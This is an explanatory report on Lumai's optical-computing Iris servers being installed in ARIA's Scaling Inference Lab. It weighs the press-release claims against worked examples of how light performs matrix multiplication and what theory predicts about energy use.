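# Lumai's optical AI servers in ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab

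## What was announced, and the background needed to judge it

Lumai, a company in Oxford, builds servers that do part of their arithmetic with beams of light. The servers are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Almost all inference now happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar silicon chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and use a great deal of electricity. On 3 November 2026, Lumai and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research in the United Kingdom, announced that Lumai's Iris servers will go into ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for new AI hardware. According to the announcement, the technology could cut data centres' power consumption by 90%.

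### The wording of the announcement

The fullest version of the announcement is Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a reprint of a press release distributed through PR Newswire, a paid service. Lumai probably wrote the release, since it has an Oxford dateline and trademark signs on the names of Lumai and its product. ARIA also endorses it. David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, contributed a statement, and the agency's programme page, *Scaling Compute*, carries the same headline.

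In that headline the Lab "deploys" Lumai's technology, but in the text below it ARIA "will deploy" the technology and "will onboard" the Iris servers. Headlines often use the present tense for future events, so this is not necessarily misleading, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think the servers were already running. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, adds to the confusion by saying that the collaboration validates the company's plans "with a real system operating in a commercial environment", although the system was not yet operating there on 3 November.

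It is unclear whether any Iris servers are running in the Lab yet, or how many ARIA will install. Guo mentions a "multi-node system", meaning a group of servers that work together, so there should be at least two. ARIA lists Lumai on its programme page as the technology partner for "Cluster 4: Optical Computing", but doesn't give the number of machines or a starting date. The cluster seems to be a recent addition, since ARIA's 10 September article, *Scaling Compute* (2026), covers three clusters, none of them Lumai's.

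The latest official news about Lumai is in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), published on 7 December by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lumai is one of three companies that will share government contracts worth £146.8 million. Guo says there that the government has selected Iris servers for the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computers for researchers. That order is separate from the Lab's installation and does not show that the Lab's servers are running.

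The November release opens with "In a world first", but it is not obvious what is first. It could mean optical inference in any data centre, or the deployment of Lumai's own type of optics. The release also makes a narrower claim, that Iris will be the first optical inference platform in this Lab, which fits ARIA's list of clusters. Whether the world-first claim is true depends on what other companies' optical machines already do.

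Lumai's release makes stronger performance claims under the headline than in the body. Directly under the headline, Lumai says it uses light "to lower data center power consumption by 90% and unlock 50x higher processing speeds". In the body, it describes a "potential" to lower power consumption by 90% and says the servers "could" bring the total cost of ownership (purchase and running costs together) down to about a tenth of that of GPU systems. Lumai also gives a figure of at least 16 times better energy efficiency per inference for Iris servers working together with silicon chips. ARIA repeats the stronger version word for word on its own page. The line keeps the American spelling of "data center" on a page that otherwise uses British spelling, which suggests that somebody pasted it from the release. The Lab had not yet installed the servers, so it cannot have measured the 90% reduction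 in them.

The release also includes an estimate that meeting a single leading AI laboratory's ambitions with conventional chips alone would cost $100 trillion within five years and need more than 1,000 gigawatts of additional power, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. The passage names neither the laboratory nor whoever made the estimate. Even if the estimate were right, it would be a reason to look for a better way of computing, but not evidence that Lumai has found one.

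### ARIA, CommonAI and Lumai

Parliament created ARIA to fund ambitious research that might lead to major breakthroughs. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsors ARIA, but ARIA chooses its projects independently. In 2024 it launched Scaling Compute, a programme of nearly £100 million with the target of making large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. The programme first funded 12 research projects. ARIA added the Lab later because of a concern it described in the September article: an improvement in one component may disappear, or become much more valuable, when the component is used in a complete system with memory, networking, software, power and cooling.

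CommonAI CIC, a non-profit that works on collaborative AI development, runs the Lab for ARIA. CIC stands for "community interest company", a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit the public. CommonAI's chief executive is Gavin Ferris, and its chairman is the computer scientist Andy Hopper. ARIA points to OpenTitan as a sign that the people involved can bring open research into wide use. OpenTitan is an open-source design for security chips that was developed at lowRISC, a similar company, and Google now deploys it.

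When Lumai launched its first product, Iris Nova, in April 2026, its press release included a statement that ARIA was "excited to partner with them". In November Lewis called Lumai's technology "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated". This implies that ARIA compared several platforms, but Lewis did not name the others or explain what the evaluation involved. ARIA can still run a fair test, but its praise so far explains why it picked Lumai and should not count as a test result.

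Lumai came out of physics research at the University of Oxford. Its entry in the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for LUMAI LIMITED (13772989)*, has it incorporated on 30 November 2021 under the name OxONN Ltd, which it kept until February 2023. Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. The Oxford Trust's *5 minutes with Lumai* (2022), from the charity whose innovation centre housed the young company, has a founding team of four:

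- Alexander Lvovsky, a professor of physics at Oxford
- Thomas Barrett, a machine learning researcher
- Xianxin Guo, the primary inventor of the company's optical training technology
- James Spall, who helped to develop the core technology

Runa Capital, an early investor, lists Tim Weil as a fifth founder on its page *Lumai* and dates the founding to 2022. Weil joined as chief executive in February 2022, after the company was incorporated, and Lumai later called Weil a co-founder.

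Lumai's original goal, in 2022, was to use light to train AI models. Its founders had patented an optical version of backpropagation, the procedure that uses a neural network's errors to correct its internal numbers, and The Oxford Trust described the aim as the first neural network trained optically from end to end. Guo and Spall also published a training method in the journal *Optica* that year, according to the trade report *Photonic computing startup Lumai lands $10M* (2025). By the time of that report, Lumai was presenting its technology as a way to run large language models, and its Iris servers are for inference. The *Optica* paper shows that the founders know how to build neural networks out of optics, but it addresses a related problem and does not test the job that Iris has to do.

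Lumai raised £1.75 million in 2022 from Runa Capital and IP Group, a British investor in university spin-outs. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, gave it a £1.1 million grant in 2023. On 2 April 2025 Lumai (2025) announced a round of more than $10 million, led by Constructor Capital. IP Group invested again, and the new investors included PhotonVentures, a Dutch fund that specialises in light-based chips, and State Farm Ventures. Lumai planned to spend the money on product development, doubling its staff and expanding in the United States.

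In that funding announcement, Lumai promised 50 times the performance of silicon-only accelerators, 10% of the power and a tenth of the cost of inference. The same three figures appeared in November 2026. In April 2025 Lumai was still a year away from launching its first product, so the figures must have started as design targets or projections, not measurements of an Iris server. Lumai may have backed them up since then, but it is a little odd that they didn't change at all after the machine was built.

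Lumai has changed its chief executive. Weil held the post in the April 2025 announcement, but Purdue University's notice for a 30 June talk, *Optical Computing for Energy-Efficient AI* (2025), names Guo as chief executive. Lumai does not seem to have announced the change. Its website now lists Guo as chief executive, Spall as chief technology officer and Lvovsky as an adviser, and no longer lists Weil.

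### What happens when a model answers a question

Suppose someone gives a language model a 10,000-token contract and asks whether the tenant may sublet, and the model answers in 100 tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and writes.

Software first turns each token into a list of numbers. The model transforms these lists in one layer after another, until it arrives at a score for every token that could come next. Most of this work consists of multiplying the lists by large grids of numbers called weights. Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same whatever the user asks. Mathematicians call such a grid a matrix, and the operation is matrix multiplication. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but a 2 × 2 matrix and a list of two are enough to show the procedure:

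```
| 2  1 |   | 4 |   | 2×4 + 1×5 |   | 13 |
| 0  3 | × | 5 | = | 0×4 + 3×5 | = | 15 |
```

The weights are on the left, and the token's list, 4 and 5, is next to them. Multiplying each row of weights by the list, number by number, and adding the products gives one number of the result. This takes four multiplications and two additions. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 takes 16 million multiplications, and doubling both dimensions quadruples that number. Lumai's case for optics begins with this growth. Its *Light over silicon* argues that as a matrix gets larger, the computing an optical system does grows with the square of the matrix's size, while the energy it uses grows at most in proportion to the size.

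The same four weights turn a second token, whose list is 1 and 2, into 4 and 6. A chip that handles both tokens together has to fetch the weights from memory only once. The two phases of inference differ in how much they benefit from this.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for all 10,000 tokens of the contract. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token of the answer, the chip has to go through all the weights again, and it uses each of them once.

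An example with round numbers shows how lopsided this is. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, needs about 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A single data centre GPU can perform on the order of 1,000 trillion operations a second and read on the order of 3.5 trillion bytes a second.

| | Prefill (10,000 tokens) | Decode (100 tokens) |
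|---|---|---|
| Time needed for arithmetic | 1.4 seconds | 0.014 seconds |
| Time needed to read the weights | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |

The chip reads from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower activity determines how long each phase takes. Prefill is limited by the speed of calculation, which engineers call being compute-bound, while decode is limited by the speed of reading from memory, or memory-bandwidth-bound. A chip with ten times the computing speed but the same memory bandwidth would process the contract in a fraction of the time but write the answer no faster.

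The example leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens to one another, which takes up a larger share of the work as documents get longer. The example also has only one user. Commercial services process requests from many users together, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them and decode makes better use of the chip. This narrows the gap between the phases but usually doesn't close it.

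Because the phases make different demands on a machine, operators can run them on separate ones, which is called disaggregated inference. One server processes the contract (prefill) and sends its intermediate results over a network to another, which writes the answer (decode). In the November release, as Photonics Online printed it, Lumai presents Iris as a partner for silicon "rather than a replacement", with Iris doing prefill and silicon chips doing decode. Lumai also says there that other makers of specialised inference hardware have mostly concentrated on decode.

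The choice makes sense because prefill involves most of the arithmetic, but it also limits what the optics can achieve alone. In the example above, an infinitely fast prefill server would save 1.4 of the 3.4 seconds. Similarly, a prefill server that used no electricity could cut a data centre's consumption by 90% only if prefill had accounted for at least 90% of it, or if the decode machines also became more efficient.

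### Computing with light and carrying data with light

Data centres have long used optical fibres to carry data between machines, and several companies are now trying to extend optical connections further into AI systems. One of them, Oriole Networks, another British company, is the Lab's partner for Cluster 3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026), its installation connects an optical network to GPUs and ordinary processors from the American chipmaker AMD. Oriole also describes its system as a world first. The light in Oriole's cluster is meant to carry numbers between chips without changing them, and AMD's chips do all the multiplying.

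An Iris server uses light to multiply and add, the only two operations the 2 × 2 example required. The brightness of a beam stands for a number. If a beam of brightness 8 passes through a filter that lets half the light through, it comes out with brightness 4, so the filter has in effect multiplied 8 by 0.5. If two beams then fall on the same detector, it registers the sum of their brightnesses.

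Optical data links and optical computing are both called "photonic" or "optical" AI, but computing with light is harder. The receiver at the end of a fibre only has to distinguish a few levels of brightness, often just two or four, and digital error correction can repair occasional mistakes. An optical computer has to read a usable number from the brightness itself, so stray light or a slightly misaligned lens directly changes the result. The long record of fibre networks is therefore weak evidence that Lumai can do this accurately, millions of times over, using less energy than a GPU.

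## How an Iris server multiplies matrices with light

An Iris server multiplies matrices with light in an optical engine and does everything else with ordinary electronic parts. In the engine, light from an array of lasers passes through lenses that copy the beams, then through a display and a final lens, before it reaches a set of detectors, according to Sally Ward-Foxton's EE Times article *Lumai Productizes Lens-Based Optical Computer* (2026). The light crosses open space between these parts, so engineers call the approach free-space optics. Lumai calls it 3D. Most other optical computers use integrated photonics, in which light runs through channels on a chip, according to Harold's *Lumai's free-space bet on optical inference*.

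### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose the engine has to multiply a token's list of three numbers by a 3 × 3 matrix of weights:

```
| 0.5  0.2  1.0 |   |  4 |   | 10 |
| 0.0  0.8  0.5 | × | 10 | = | 11 |
| 1.0  0.1  0.5 |   |  6 |   |  8 |
```

1. Three lasers, side by side, shine with brightnesses of 4, 10 and 6.
2. A lens stretches each beam into a vertical stripe, so that it covers one column of the display. Every pixel in the first column now receives 4, every pixel in the second 10, and every pixel in the third 6.
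3. The display has nine pixels, one for each weight. A pixel with the weight 0.5 lets half of its light through, and a pixel with the weight 0 blocks it all.
4. The final lens squeezes the light from each row of pixels into a single spot.
5. A detector at each spot measures the total brightness, and the electronics turn the measurement back into a digital number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Detector reads |
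|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 1.0 = 6 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 4 × 0.0 = 0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 11 |
| Row 3 | 4 × 1.0 = 4 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 8 |

The example is simplified, because a lens that copies a beam also divides its light. The first laser would have to emit 12 to put 4 on each of three pixels. With 2,048 rows, each pixel gets about a two-thousandth of a laser's light, but each detector collects light from a whole row of pixels, which largely makes up for the loss.

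All nine multiplications happen at once, as the light passes through the display. Three lasers and three detectors are enough for nine multiplications, and 2,048 of each would be enough for 4.2 million, which is why Lumai expects larger matrices to use less energy per operation. For the next token, the brightness of the lasers changes but the display stays the same. Keeping the display unchanged suits prefill, which processes thousands of tokens per prompt.

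A US patent application, *Optical multiplication system and optical multiplication method* (2025), shows how lenses can do the copying and the adding. Many of the lenses are cylindrical. They curve in only one direction, so they can spread or squeeze light vertically without changing its width. The application probably comes from Lumai's founders, since *Photonic computing startup Lumai lands $10M* names Guo and Spall on a pending application with the same title. The machine it describes uses a different light source from Iris, so its numbers are not Iris's specifications.

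*Single-Shot Optical Neural Network* (2022) describes an academic design that arranges the optics another way. It puts the inputs in a two-dimensional array, copies the whole array onto many blocks of weights, and gives each block one row of the matrix. Electronics do the adding in that design, whereas in Iris a lens does it. Ward-Foxton reports that Iris has 1,024 lasers, which could form a 32-by-32 square. Iris might therefore also copy its inputs as a block instead of as stripes, which would not change the arithmetic.

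### Negative numbers

About half of a language model's weights are negative, and so are many of the numbers in a token's list. But neither a beam's brightness nor the fraction of light a pixel lets through can be negative. The usual remedy is to add an offset that makes every number positive, do the multiplication, and then subtract the offset's effect.

The display in the example can represent weights from −1 to 1 if each pixel's setting is the weight plus 1, divided by 2. A weight of −1 becomes 0, a weight of 0 becomes 0.5, and a weight of 1 stays at 1. Under this rule, the nine pixels above stand for a different matrix:

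```
|  0.0  -0.6   1.0 |   |  4 |   |  0 |
| -1.0   0.6   0.0 | × | 10 | = |  2 |
|  1.0  -0.8   0.0 |   |  6 |   | -4 |
```

The optical step is unchanged, so the detectors again read 10, 11 and 8. To recover the true results, the electronics double each reading and subtract the sum of the inputs (4 + 10 + 6 = 20), which gives 0, 2 and −4. The same sum is used for every row, so the electronics calculate it only once per token.

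Negative inputs work in a similar way. If the token's real list is −2, 4 and 0, adding 6 to each number gives the brightnesses 4, 10 and 6. This makes each result too large by 6 times the sum of that row's weights. The weights in the first row add up to 0.4, so the electronics subtract 2.4 from that row's result, 0, to get the correct answer, −2.4. This correction depends only on the weights, so the software can calculate it before the model handles any prompts.

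Multiplying by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix takes 4.2 million multiplications, and totalling the inputs adds only about 2,000 additions. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. If the second detector is wrong by 1%, it reads 11.11 instead of 11, and the final result becomes 2.22 instead of 2. The error grows to 11% because the subtraction removes most of the signal but none of the error. This tends to get worse with longer lists, because the offsets always add up while the positive and negative products partly cancel.

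The patent application also covers a method that avoids offsets. It uses coherent light, whose waves stay in step, and compares light that has passed through the displays with a reference beam that has bypassed them. A wave that is upside down relative to the reference can represent a negative number. Such a machine is sensitive to movements smaller than a wavelength of light, and it is hard to keep lenses that still in a server rack. Iris represents numbers by brightness, so it needs offsets or some substitute, such as separate pixels for positive and negative weights. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* describes the encoding as proprietary, so the method in Iris may differ from the textbook one.

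### Matrix size and precision

Ward-Foxton reports 1,024 laser sources but matrices of 2,048 × 2,048. These figures conflict only on the number of columns, because each column needs its own input and 1,024 lasers can supply only half of 2,048 columns at a time. The number of lasers does not limit the rows, since lenses can copy one beam onto 2,048 rows.

One explanation is that the engine works in two passes. A machine with a single laser could multiply the 2 × 2 matrix from the earlier example by sending the 4 through the first column to get 8 and 0, then the 5 through the second column to get 5 and 15. It would then add the two sets of results electronically to get 13 and 15. This method takes twice as long and needs twice as many readings as a single pass.

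The figures could also belong to different machines. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives the size as "up to" 2048×2048, below a heading about Iris Aura and Iris Tetra, the planned successors to Iris Nova, so Nova might have 1,024 inputs and the later servers 2,048. But Harold calls 2,048 × 2,048 the "native" size of the Iris architecture, which suggests one pass and does not single out the later models. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, but neither is certain. The difference affects speed, because a 1,024 × 1,024 engine does a quarter as much work per pass as a 2,048 × 2,048 one.

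Both sizes are smaller than the matrices in a large language model, so the software has to cut the matrices into tiles. Lumai runs Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable language models, on Nova. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, many matrices measure 4,096 × 4,096. The software can cut each of these into four tiles of 2,048 × 2,048, and the electronics add up the partial results.

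Lumai gives the precision as "INT4/INT8-equivalent". INT4 and INT8 are integer formats with 4 and 8 bits, which allow 16 and 256 possible values. Brightness varies continuously and an optical engine has no integers inside it, so by "equivalent" Lumai presumably means that the errors are about as small as those from rounding to 4 or 8 bits. It is unclear whether this applies to the inputs, the weights or the sums, and the sums are the hardest to keep that precise.

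On a digital chip, adding 2,048 products of 8-bit numbers can give any whole number up to about 133 million, and the chip normally keeps every digit. If an optical engine's detector circuit distinguishes 256 levels over the same range, each level covers about 520,000 possible values. Real sums cluster in a small part of the range, so engineers can adjust the scale to fit them and lose much less precision. An optical engine with 8-bit inputs and weights can still be less accurate than an INT8 chip. Lumai says it uses "hardware-aware" quantization, which means rounding a model's numbers in a way that accounts for the machine's limits.

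Another of Lumai's patent applications describes a way to simplify what the lasers must do. According to the abstract in IPqwery's *Lumai Limited*, the machine receives a number as a sequence of symbols and combines the results using signals that fade with time. Suppose the input is 6, which is 110 in binary, and the weight is 0.5. The laser could send the digits in reverse order, as off, on, on, and the detector would receive 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If each signal fades by half before the next arrives, the total at the end is 0 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Multiplying by 4, a fixed scale factor, gives 3, which is 6 × 0.5.

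A laser that only switches on and off is much easier to control than one that must produce 256 exact brightnesses. But an 8-bit number would take eight flashes, so the lasers would have to flash eight times as fast to process numbers at the same rate. The abstract does not mention Iris, and Lumai may not use the method in its Iris servers.

### How fast the lasers and the display can change

The patent application's design has two displays, one for the inputs and one for the weights. Because displays are slow, the design also includes a deflector, which steers a light beam with sound waves. The first display holds 200 input lists, one per row, and the deflector lights up the rows one after another, for half a microsecond each.

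If the display takes 100 microseconds to refresh, the design without a deflector handles 10,000 lists a second. The design with a deflector handles 200 lists every 200 microseconds (100 for the sweep and 100 for the refresh), or a million a second.

Iris uses lasers instead of the first display, which should remove this limit. DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that Lumai's system used transceivers, which send and receive light in fibre networks. Lasers in modern transceivers can change brightness billions of times a second.

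Lumai refers to "high optical clock speeds" without giving a number, but one of its older claims allows an estimate. *Photonic computing startup Lumai lands $10M* reported in 2025 that Lumai's website gave the technology a near-term speed limit of up to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. One pass through a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix takes about 8.4 million operations, counting multiplications and additions separately, so a single engine would need a clock speed of about 12 gigahertz, or 12 billion passes a second, to reach that limit. Nova's actual clock speed could be far lower, since the claim was about what the technology might do.

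The display that holds the weights is a harder problem. The patent application names two types:

| | Micromirror display | Liquid-crystal display |
|---|---|---|
| How a pixel works | A tiny mirror, either on or off | A layer of liquid crystal with 8 or 10 bits of control |
| Maximum rewriting speed | About 10,000 times a second | About 50–60 times a second |
| Time to show all the tiles of Llama 3 8B once | 0.17 seconds | 28 seconds |
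| Time to show all the tiles of Llama 3 70B once | 1.6 seconds | 4.5 minutes |

The times in the last two rows assume a single display running at its top speed. The layers of the 8-billion-weight model fill 1,664 tiles of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, and those of the 70-billion-weight model fill 16,320. The micromirror times are also too short, because a mirror that is either on or off cannot show a weight of 0.3 by itself. A display could use a group of 255 mirrors for each 8-bit weight, but one tile would need about a billion mirrors. It could instead switch the mirrors on and off several times for each weight, which would make it slower.

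Lumai does not seem to have published which type Iris uses, and Ward-Foxton's word "display" could mean either. The precision and the size of the matrix suggest liquid crystal, since a 4K panel has enough pixels for a whole tile and each pixel can show intermediate levels. The speed is evidence against it, because one liquid-crystal display rewritten 60 times a second would take 28 seconds per token in decode. Lumai says Nova runs both Llama models in real time, so Nova must have a faster display, many displays, or electronics that do most of the decode.

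In prefill the display's speed matters less, because the engine can send many tokens through a tile before replacing it, but the number of tokens has to be very large. At a billion lists a second, a 10,000-token contract passes through a tile in 10 microseconds. A display that takes 100 microseconds to change would leave the lasers idle most of the time, and the operator would need about 100,000 tokens per tile to keep them busy. A 60-hertz display would require about 17 million. In Harold's article, Lumai's head of product, Phillip Burr, discusses why batch size (how much input a machine processes together) matters for Iris, and the slow display is probably a large part of the reason.

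### The electronics around the optical engine

Iris Nova contains a CPU, which is a general-purpose processor, and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The CPU runs the steps that the optical engine cannot do or cannot do accurately enough. The FPGA converts digital numbers into light and back. Lumai's software assigns each operation to the appropriate part. Lumai plans to replace the CPU and FPGA with one custom chip, which should do the same jobs faster and with less power but will be expensive to design and much harder to change.

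Users' programs should not have to deal with any of this. In Nenni's *CEO Interview with Xianxin Guo of Lumai* (2026), Guo says the processor has a standard interface and passes the matrix calculations to the optics. Lumai also says the servers fit ordinary racks and use air cooling.

The server returns to electronics so often mainly because a language model alternates between matrix multiplications and non-linear steps. A non-linear step changes numbers in a way that multiplying by fixed weights can't, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Lenses and a display can only scale beams and add them. The patent application includes a machine that sends light through several displays in a row without converting it in between, which would save a good deal of energy. But this would help in few places, because most of a model's large matrices have a non-linear step between them.

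The inventors calculate that that machine would perform 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second when doing two multiplications in a row. Their formula counts every combination of a number from each of the three matrices. A digital chip would multiply the first two matrices and then multiply the result by the third, which takes about a thousandth as many operations with the dimensions in the application. Lumai's figures for Iris do not seem to rely on this kind of counting, but operations per second are comparable between machines only if both figures count only the necessary operations.

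Conversion also requires a huge flow of data. An engine with 2,048 inputs of one byte each, running a billion times a second, takes in about 2 trillion bytes a second and produces at least as many. At 12 gigahertz, the input alone would be about 25 trillion bytes a second, seven times as much as the GPU in the earlier example reads from its memory. The lasers may be able to run that fast, but the engine can't unless its electronics keep up. In Nova, the FPGA and the memory probably set the clock speed.

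Lumai says the memory has three tiers but doesn't specify them. Normally, a small, fast tier holds the numbers in immediate use, and larger, slower ones hold the rest. The memory stores the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up about 130,000 bytes per token at two bytes per number, or 1.3 billion bytes for the 10,000-token contract. When a separate machine does the decode, Iris has to send it the whole cache over the network.

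### How much of Llama runs in light

Lumai says that 90% of the Llama workload runs optically. This is plausible as a share of the arithmetic, but it is unclear whether Lumai is measuring arithmetic, time or energy.

Llama is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each of its layers contains several kinds of work:

- **Multiplication by the weights.** This is the natural job for the optical engine.
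- **Attention.** This also consists mainly of matrix multiplication, but both sides come from the user's prompt, so the display would need new contents for every prompt and every layer. Llama 3 also divides attention into lists of 128 numbers, which would use only a sixteenth of the width of a 2,048-input engine. It probably runs electronically.
- **Non-linear steps**, such as rescaling each list and turning attention scores into percentages. They involve little arithmetic, but they have to run electronically.

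If the weights run optically and attention does not, the optical share falls as the prompt gets longer. For Llama 3 8B, the published dimensions of the model give these shares:

| Length of prompt | Share of arithmetic that involves the weights |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 98% |
| 6,000 tokens | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 84% |
| 100,000 tokens | 35% |

So Lumai's 90% would be about right for a prompt of 6,000 tokens. For very long prompts, the electronics would do most of the work. This seems to conflict with Guo's statement to Nenni that the technology is especially effective for long inputs, unless Lumai has found a good way to do attention with light or the planned chip will compute attention very quickly.

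The 10% of the work that stays electronic limits the gains within prefill, just as decode limits them for the whole job. If that work takes 10% of prefill's time and energy on a GPU, and takes just as much of both on an Iris server, prefill can be at most ten times faster, and its energy use can fall by 90% only if the optics, lasers and conversion use no energy. To reach Lumai's figures of 50 times the speed and 90% less power, the electronics would have to be considerably more efficient than a GPU at their share of the work, or that share would have to be smaller than 10%.

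## What theory predicts about the energy cost of optical computing

In theory, an optical engine as large as Iris's needs about 10 femtojoules for each multiplication, a thirtieth of one estimate for a GPU. (A femtojoule, or fJ, is a quadrillionth of a joule, or a thousandth of a picojoule, pJ.) Most of that energy is used for conversion, and a larger engine performs more multiplications per conversion. The saving disappears unless many tokens share the same weights. Estimates from models that include memory and other electronics range from half of a GPU's energy to less than a hundredth of it.

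### Why larger matrices need less energy per multiplication

The 3 × 3 example needed three lasers and three detectors for nine multiplications. In general, multiplying a list by an N × N matrix takes N² multiply-adds, where a multiply-add is one multiplication plus the addition of its product to a running total. The electronics convert only N numbers into light and N sums back again, so the energy per multiply-add is:

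```
N × E_in  +  N × E_out       E_in + E_out
----------------------   =   ------------
          N²                      N
```

E_in is the energy needed to send one number into the optics, and E_out is the energy needed to read one result. Doubling N halves the energy per multiply-add. But a digital chip uses roughly the same energy for every multiply-add, however large the matrix is.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, collected figures for the electronics that a number passes through on its way in and out:

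| Step | Energy per number |
|---|---|
| Reading 8 bits from on-chip memory | 2.4 pJ |
| Digital-to-analogue conversion, 5 bits | 10 pJ |
| Amplifying the detector's signal | 2.4 pJ |
| Analogue-to-digital conversion, 7 bits | 3.2 pJ |
| Writing 8 bits to on-chip memory | 2.4 pJ |
| **Total** | **20.4 pJ** |

The first two steps make up E_in (12.4 pJ) and the other three make up E_out (8 pJ). The formula then gives:

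| | N = 64 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per pass | 4,096 | 4.2 million |
| Conversions per pass | 128 | 4,096 |
| Energy per multiply-add, converters only | 206 fJ | 6.4 fJ |
| Energy per multiply-add, all five steps | 318 fJ | 10 fJ |

Anderson and colleagues put a digital multiply-add at about 300 fJ on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Compared with that, a 64-wide optical engine saves no energy, while a 2,048-wide one saves 97%. But *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) assumes only 70 fJ for a GPU, which would reduce the 2,048-wide engine's saving to 86%. Lumai's 90% is between these two savings, so even for the arithmetic alone, whether theory supports it depends on which GPU figure is used.

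Lumai advertises up to 100 TOPS/W, or 100 trillion operations per second per watt. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so this is 20 fJ per multiply-add. This is twice the theoretical figure, so the claim is at least physically plausible.

N in the formula is the width of the engine, so a larger model does not increase it. The software cuts a model's 8,192 × 8,192 matrix into 16 tiles of 2,048 × 2,048. The electronics then send each input four times and read each output in four parts, so the energy per multiply-add stays at 10 fJ. Matrices smaller than a tile use more energy per multiply-add because they leave part of the display empty.

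At least one complete system shows this scaling, though less steeply than the formula predicts. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports that its photonic-electronic system becomes 32 times as efficient as the matrices become 64 times as wide, from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024. Even at the largest size, the system is only about as efficient as an Nvidia RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers. The optical step is efficient, and most of the overhead is in the converters and digital logic.

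Handling negative numbers can use more energy. Anderson and colleagues split the inputs and weights into positive and negative parts and run four multiplications instead of one. This would raise the conversion energy from 10 fJ to about 40 fJ, but their energy estimate seems to count each number only once. Using offsets avoids the extra multiplications but requires greater precision.

### What each extra bit of precision costs

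Light arrives as photons, and the number reaching a detector varies randomly. If the average is n, the typical variation is √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. *Universal Function Approximation via Diffractive Optical Processors* (2026) uses this relation to work out how much light an optical processor needs. Each additional bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as many photons.

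A detector needs about 65,000 photons, or 10 fJ of light, for 8-bit precision (one part in 256). Spread over a row of 2,048 multiplications, that comes to 0.005 fJ per multiply-add, which is why most published estimates put the energy of the light itself near zero.

The lasers' energy use may not be negligible in an engine that uses offsets. If subtracting the offset removes nine-tenths of the signal, the reading has to be ten times as precise, which takes 100 times the light. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2019) allows up to another factor of ten for inefficient lasers and light lost on the way. Together, these factors would raise the lasers' energy use to about 5 fJ per multiply-add, half as much as conversion uses. Amplifiers also add noise, which takes more light to overcome.

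Finer converters also use more energy. Anderson and colleagues calculate the energy of an analogue-to-digital converter as 24.8 fJ for each level it can distinguish. A 7-bit converter distinguishes 128 levels, which gives the 3.2 pJ in the table. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels, so 8 bits take 6.3 pJ and 10 bits take 25 pJ. These figures are rough. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) assumes 4 pJ for 8 bits. Tomich and colleagues quote 25–80 fJ per sample in their introduction but use Anderson's much higher values in their calculations. The lower figures may be the energy per level.

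The number of bits a language model uses therefore affects its energy use as well as its accuracy. Anderson and colleagues simulated a small model similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. With 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs the loss was 3.007, almost the same as the 3.006 at higher precision. With 5-bit outputs it rose to 3.40. The energy table assumes 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, so the 10 fJ figure depends on larger models tolerating that precision too.

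According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional hardware for neural networks, noise typically limits optical computers to 4–8 bits of precision. The designs in *Green Light* (2026) work around this by building an 8-bit result from 4-bit pieces. The number 183, for example, is 11 × 16 + 7, and both 11 and 7 fit into 4 bits. Splitting both the input and the weight like this turns one multiplication into four. The converters can then use much less energy, but the engine either runs at a quarter of the speed or needs four times the hardware.

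*Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026), a design study co-written by Lumai's chief technology officer, James Spall, describes an engine with 2,048 × 2,048 weights that takes in 8 billion lists a second. The engine is the same size as Iris but differs in splitting one laser into coherent beams. Its converters, amplifiers and on-chip memory would draw about 330 watts, at 20.4 pJ per input-output pair. Its light would take under 2 watts at 0.1 pJ per detector, a value that Hamerly and colleagues use as an example. The engine would perform 67,000 trillion operations a second, so even 330 watts would be very efficient if the rest of the server could keep it busy.

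### Loading the weights

The formula so far assumes that the weights are already on the display. Putting them there takes energy, which all the tokens that pass through before the next change can share:

```
energy per multiply-add  =  (E_in + E_out) / N  +  E_weight / B
```

B is the number of those tokens. Hamerly and colleagues include a similar term and estimate that generating a weight may take more than 1 pJ, counting memory and driver circuits.

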